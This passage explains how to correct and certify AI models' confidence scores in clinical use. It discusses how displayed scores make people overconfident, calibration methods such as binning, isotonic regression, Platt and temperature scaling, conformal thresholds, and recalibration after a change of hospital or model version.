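| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| Answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

Seeing the model's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. Also showing them the model's confidence score didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and it made them clearly more overconfident.

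Seeing the model's answer did the most harm when the model's confidence was 90% or lower, the sort of answer a threshold would send to a person. It didn't make people more accurate, but it increased their overconfidence by about 13 points.

Other studies mostly agree that AI systems can make people more confident, though the size of the effect varies. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney and pregnancy specialists became significantly more confident with an AI system's help but not significantly more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more sure of their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's confidence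 barely changed when they saw the AI's answer. It rose only after they read an explanation, and the explanation didn't make them more accurate.

Doctors are also less likely to reject a wrong answer that looks well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered on their own and then saw a model's answers with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The study didn't test confidence scores, but a wrong answer marked "95%" could plausibly have a similar effect.

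A clinic can avoid some of this by using the score to choose which notes a nurse reads, but hiding the score from the nurse. In the volunteer experiment, people who saw only the answer were almost as accurate as those who also saw the score, and much less overconfident. For notes below the threshold, hiding the model's label as well may be better, at least until the nurse has decided.

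## Correcting confidence scores with local labelled cases

A clinic can correct a model's confidence scores if it knows how overconfident the model is on the clinic's records. It needs a set of records with known labels, the model's score for each, and a rule that converts the original scores into corrected ones.

### Four rules for remapping a score

Histogram binning sorts the labelled answers into bins by score and gives each later answer the accuracy of its bin:

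new score = right answers in the bin / all answers in the bin

This is the correction that gave each level of the 200 notes its own accuracy and turned 0.95 into 0.80.

Isotonic regression also relies on observed accuracy, but never gives a higher old score a lower new one. Among all rules τ that meet this condition, it picks the one that minimises

sum over labelled answers of (τ(old score) − outcome)²

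Isotonic regression merges neighbouring score levels wherever accuracy falls as the score rises. For example, if 24 of 30 answers scored 0.80 are right (an accuracy of 0.80) but only 45 of 60 are right at the next level up (0.75), both levels get a corrected score of 69/90 = 0.77.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve to the log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(new score) = a + b × logit(old score)

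The constant a moves all the scores up or down. A value of b below 1 means the old scores were too extreme, as *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) explains.

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 0 and b = 1/T:

logit(new score) = logit(old score) / T

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. If the software has a raw value for each of several labels, it divides them all by T before converting them into probabilities. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, a study of eye disease, fits T in the usual way, by minimising the log loss, which is −ln(probability given to the correct outcome) averaged over the labelled cases. T is calculated from labelled data, unlike the temperature that controls how random a model's output is, which users choose by hand (*The Well-Tempered Classifier*, 2026).

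For the 200 answers, log loss is lowest at a T of about 2.05 and ECE at about 2.12. Dividing by a T of 2.12 lowers the log-odds of a 0.95 score from 2.944 to 1.389, which corresponds to a score of 0.80. The table shows how each rule changes the other scores.

| Old score | Temperature scaling, T = 2.12 | Platt scaling, a = 0.30, b = 0.37 | Histogram binning or isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
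| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| ECE (originally 0.135) | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0 |
| AUROC (originally 0.569) | 0.569 | 0.569 | 0.569 |

A clinic that accepts answers scored 0.90 or more would have accepted the answers for 160 notes before the correction. Afterwards, no score is above about 0.80, so a nurse reads every note. That is right for a clinic that wants 90% accuracy, but the scores still rank the notes in the same order, so the errors are no easier to find.

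The ECEs in the table are too low because each rule was tested on the same answers used to fit it. Histogram binning always gets an ECE of 0 on those answers. Temperature scaling fits only one number, T, but with 200 answers the 95% interval for T is still about 1.6 to 2.8, so a raw score of 0.95 could reasonably be corrected to anywhere from 0.74 to 0.86. A clinic therefore has to keep some labelled records out of the fit and test the corrected scores on those.

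More flexible correction methods need more labelled cases. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026), which used data from 205 patients, found that isotonic regression overcorrected badly and recommends Platt scaling for small samples. With more data, isotonic regression can outperform simpler methods. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), language models extracted from clinical notes whether a finding was present or absent. The researchers fitted corrections on 30% of the data and tested them on the rest. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B's token probabilities from 0.048 to 0.033, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.002. Claude Haiku 4.5's stated confidence hardly needed correcting because its ECE was already only 0.014.

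Temperature and Platt scaling cannot correct a stated confidence of 100%, because its log-odds are infinite and stay infinite after division by any temperature T. Scores from a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave 100% for most of its answers in Dai and Wang's tests, need binning or isotonic regression instead, or must be capped below 100% before the fit.

### Remapped scores on medical image questions

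Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested these rules on eight open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families, which answered questions about radiology images. All eight were overconfident, and larger models were no better calibrated. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Platt scaling lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. None of the prompts they tried came close to that. (With equal-count bins, the error after Platt scaling was still about 0.10.)

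As in the 200-note example, AUROC stayed where it was. To raise it, the researchers added a second input, h, which measures how far the model's answers depart from the image. It comes from comparing ten answers to the original image with ten answers to a slightly altered copy. The new score is

σ(a × confidence + b × h + d)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and b turned out negative or zero in every fit. Two answers with the same stated confidence can now get different scores. For Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions, the AUROC rose from 0.710 to 0.771, and the average gain over all eight models was 5.3 points. The price is 20 extra answers per question. The correction needed few labels, since 10 to 25 gave most of the benefit and more than 200 added little.

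### How many answers local labels can certify

Guaranteeing an error rate takes far more labels. Conformal methods can do this even with a poor model. Suppose a clinic has 99 labelled notes and looks up the probability the model gave each note's correct label. The clinic uses the tenth-lowest of these probabilities as a cut-off and, for each new note, outputs every label whose probability is at least that high. The output will include the correct label at least 90% of the time, although with a poor model it will often include both labels. The guarantee requires the labelled and new notes to be exchangeable, i.e. to resemble one pile of notes in random order.

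A related method, Learn-then-Test, limits the error rate among accepted answers. It tries many thresholds on the labelled cases, calculates the highest plausible error rate for each, and keeps the most permissive threshold for which that rate is within the tolerance. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, applied it to medical image questions with 100 candidate thresholds and a 5% risk that the guarantee fails. With these settings, strict tolerances require many labelled cases. Under their rule for a single model, a threshold that accepts only correct answers needs 39 accepted answers to certify a 20% error limit, 82 for 10% and 168 for 5%. If some accepted answers are wrong, more are needed.

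The study tested nine confidence scores. Two came from token probabilities. Three came from questioning the model again, either by asking whether its answer was correct, asking for a rating from 0 to 100, or rewording the question ten times. The other four came from probes, which are small networks that take the model's internal state as input and were trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. Five open models from 2024 and 2025 answered questions from SLAKE (X-rays, CT and MRI), PATH-VQA (pathology) and GMAI-MMBench (many kinds of medical image). GPT-5 mini graded the answers.

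A site with no labelled cases could only pick a threshold such as 0.8, without being able to check its error rate. For two of the probes, more than 20% of the classifications accepted at this threshold were wrong in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, probe and dataset in which any were accepted. The worst error rate was 72%.

A site with labelled cases can use all of them to certify a threshold, or use half to train a new probe and the other half to certify a threshold. The table shows the certified threshold's coverage on SLAKE with the BICR probe at a 20% error limit, averaged over five random draws of the labels.

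| Model (accuracy) | 500 labels, all for threshold | 500 labels, half for new probe | 1,000 labels, all for threshold | 1,000 labels, half for new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B (72%) | 5.7% | 43.0% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (68%) | 48.7% | 5.1% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B (65%) | 15.0% | 18.9% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 (52%) | 0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B (48%) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

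With 1,000 labels, training a new probe improved results for every model that could certify anything. With 500, it made the result much worse for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose old probe already worked well and mainly needed labels to set the threshold. Both options use the same labels, so a site can try both. Pooled over the five models, certified coverage with 1,000 labels was 6.8% for the old probe and 37.6% for the new one. Using the same half of the labels for Platt scaling instead gave 15.0%, a gain over the old probe only because it put the five models' scores on a common scale. For a single model, Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't beat using all the labels to set the threshold.

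These results are less impressive than they look because the error limit is so loose. If a site accepts every answer, InternVL3.5-14B is wrong 28% of the time on SLAKE, and the guarantee brings that down to 20% for 70% of the answers. At a 10% limit, the best average for any model with a new probe was 26.9%, and at 5% no answers could be certified with any score. SLAKE also has about 12 questions per image, and the same images appear among the labelled and the test questions, whereas a hospital sees new images every day. When the researchers treated images as the units, the pooled figure fell from 37.6% to 30.6% for the new probe and to zero for the old one.

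The guarantee held up well. Across all label budgets, the certified thresholds for single models exceeded 20% error on the test questions in 1 of 210 cases. Without certification, the most permissive threshold that had stayed within 20% error on the labelled answers exceeded that limit on the test questions in 409 of 778 cases. A low ECE did not help in choosing a score. Another probe, InternalInspector, had an ECE of 0.031 on SLAKE but certified less than average token probability did.

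Part of what the new probe learned did not depend on the images. A simple classifier given only the question's text and category reached an AUROC of 0.786 on SLAKE when predicting whether the models would be right, compared with 0.695 for the old BICR probe and 0.835 for the new one. Some types of question are easier, and a clinic could identify them with a table of accuracy by question type.

### Adopting and auditing a correction

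Dey and colleagues explain why remapping confidence scores can help only up to a point. They split the expected Brier score into chance variation that no predictor could remove, differences between cases that the confidence score doesn't capture, and error in the map from score to accuracy. Remapping affects only the last of these. If a model gives every answer 0.9 and 80% are right, its Brier score is 0.17. Changing every confidence score to 0.8 lowers the Brier score to 0.16, and no other remapping can lower it further.

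A correction that lowers the Brier score can still disrupt a clinic's workflow if the clinic accepts answers using a fixed confidence threshold. On mathematics problems, one correction lowered a Qwen model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted at a threshold of 0.90 fell from 73% to zero.

Before adopting a correction, Dey and colleagues test it on fresh labelled cases with a kind of bet. The stake starts at 1, and each case multiplies it by

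1 − s × D / B

where D is the new score's squared error minus the old one's, B is the largest value D could have, and s is the fraction at risk. The stake grows when the new score does better. If the new score is no better on average, the stake has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, so a clinic that adopts the correction only at 20 rarely adopts a useless one. (The actual test averages over five values of s and demands more when there are several candidates.) Changing 0.9 to 0.8 in the example above would take about 470 labelled answers to pass, if exactly 80% were right. Fitting that correction takes far fewer.

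One proposed method for a site with no labels is to train a probe on labelled cases from elsewhere, run it on the site's own unlabelled cases, and fit the isotonic map to the probe's predictions. In six tests on new tasks, subjects or difficulty levels, this lowered the Brier score by 5 to 16% compared with a map fitted to the labelled cases from elsewhere. Using the probe's predictions directly worked even better. The method depends on the probe's errors cancelling out among cases with the same confidence score. If the probe's predictions are all 0.08 too high, the corrected scores will also be 0.08 too high, and collecting more unlabelled cases won't fix this.

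Their audit then checks for errors remaining after the correction. It subtracts each answer's score from its outcome and tests whether the differences vary with any feature of the case. In a controlled test, two subgroups had opposite errors that cancelled at every score. The audit detected these errors when it had the relevant features, but a test that used only the score could not.

An audit that finds no fault proves little. It can detect only patterns that its features describe, so an audit based on species and age would miss a model's failures on records from a particular branch. It may also have too few cases to detect a fault. If the model misreads 2% of notes in some systematic way, a sample of 200 will contain about four of them. Dey and colleagues prove that the remaining error is not necessarily small when an audit finds no fault.

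### Replacing the score or training the model

If the original confidence score barely varies, as with Qwen 2.5 7B's predictions of kidney injury, correcting it requires additional information. Dasula and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether Qwen's prediction for each patient was correct. Its inputs were Qwen's confidence, the confidence of a conventional model (XGBoost), the difference between them, and four measures of how much the two models agreed on which features mattered.

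| Score for Qwen's answers, four examples in prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's stated confidence | 0.254 | 0.533 |
| Logistic regression | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| XGBoost with Platt scaling | 0.080 | 0.710 |

The logistic regression has the lowest ECE, but it is barely better than using Qwen's overall accuracy of 68.3% as the confidence score for every patient. The version with the higher ECE is much more useful for choosing which answers to check. But a hospital that can run this correction already has the conventional model, which was right for 82.3% of the patients. Qwen was right and the conventional model wrong for only 9 of the 300 patients, and choosing between the two models by confidence did not beat the conventional model. The result supports the correction method more than it supports using Qwen on this task.

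Training can also change the confidence a model states. *Just how sure are you?* trained two small models, MedGemma 4B and Qwen2-VL 7B, on 4,000 questions from the medical image set OmniMedVQA. For each question, the researchers measured how often the model was right in ten runs and penalised the squared difference between that share and its stated confidence. They also penalised confidence far from 0.5. Another penalty applied if removing the image changed confidence more or less than it changed accuracy. A last term in the training objective kept the answers close to the original model's.

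| Model and test set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2-VL, OmniMedVQA | 0.381 | 0.136 | 0.567 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2-VL, PMC-VQA | 0.504 | 0.058 | 0.517 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2-VL, MedXpertQA | 0.790 | 0.314 | 0.501 | 0.487 |

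MedGemma became far better at separating right from wrong answers on new questions from the dataset it had trained on, but its ECE rose, probably because of the pull towards 0.5. With the weights used for MedGemma, and ignoring the other terms, the best score for a question it gets right with probability p would be 0.2p + 0.4. This is at most 0.6, which is too low for a test on which 80% of its answers were right.

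The same adjustment also helps on hard questions. On MedXpertQA, where MedGemma was right 23% of the time, the scores came down and the ECE fell by more than two thirds. The AUROC stayed near chance, however, so the scores still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On PMC-VQA, which neither model had trained on, both measures improved, so some of what the models learned carried over to a new dataset.

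*CALIBER*, which trained general models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, also found that ECE is easier to improve than discrimination. Its training method gave the lowest ECE in seven of eight comparisons with other methods, but with the 7-billion-parameter model its AUROC was best or tied for best on only two of four tests.

### A new hospital or a new model version

The main weakness of all these methods is that a correction fitted in one place can be wrong in the next. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children, in which a language model reads the notes and a conventional model calculates the risk. The researchers fitted a logistic correction of the Platt type at two German hospitals. In Regensburg it had an intercept of −2.936 and a slope of 1.113, and in Düsseldorf −0.060 and 0.513. Used as a and b in the formula above,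 these turn a risk of 0.80 into about 0.20 in Regensburg and 0.66 in Düsseldorf. A doctor in Düsseldorf who used the Regensburg correction would see a low risk for a child who more likely than not had appendicitis. (Both corrections were tested on the patients used to fit them, so even the local ones need checking.)

With conventional medical models, a single temperature can also fail to correct confidence scores across different groups of patients. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, a temperature fitted on the original mammograms lowered one model's ECE in another population only from 0.400 to 0.350. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* applied one temperature to four groups of patients. Among the patients at highest risk, the predicted risk of death was too low in two groups and too high in the other two,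 so no single temperature could have suited all four.

But some corrections still work at hospitals other than those where they were fitted. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes a model that predicted an average risk of 28.4% at outside hospitals, where 8.7% of patients had the condition. Platt scaling fitted on the developers' own patients brought the average prediction to 8.6%. The model had overestimated risk because its developers trained it on extra positive cases, and that error occurs wherever the model is used. A correction is less likely to work at a new hospital when the error comes from the patients or the way staff write their notes.

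If only the frequency of a condition has changed, the odds adjustment from the veterinary section is enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) suggests estimating the new frequency from 50 to 200 labelled cases. Fifty is rather few for a rare class. If 15% of animals die, a sample of 50 gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 27% for the death rate.

A correction can also become less effective when the format of the text changes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a histogram correction for Laya, the open model that returns probabilities, and then put the same texts in capital letters. Accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and the average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The old correction reduced the ECE to 0.169, and a new one fitted on the capitalised texts reduced it to 0.116. A clinic that changes its record software or starts dictating notes may therefore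 keep only part of the correction's benefit.

A new model version can make an old correction harmful. In *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), Gemma 4 models needed a large correction before further training, but their best temperatures were much closer to 1 afterwards. A clinic that installed the retrained model and kept the old temperature would push well-calibrated scores too far towards 0.5. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a site using certified thresholds must also label cases and certify again after a change of scanner, case mix or question style.

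Calibration can also drift while the model stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes seven kidney-injury models that kept their discrimination over nine years but lost calibration as the frequency of the condition and its links to the predictors changed. Monitoring only AUROC would not have detected the loss of calibration.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of labelled items and running it again whenever the provider, model version or settings change. This also works for closed models, since it needs only their answers and scores. A fixed set can't reveal a change in the patients, so the clinic also has to label some recent records from time to time. It needs a fairly large number of them, because with 100 records it would probably notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75% but could easily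 miss a fall to 85%.
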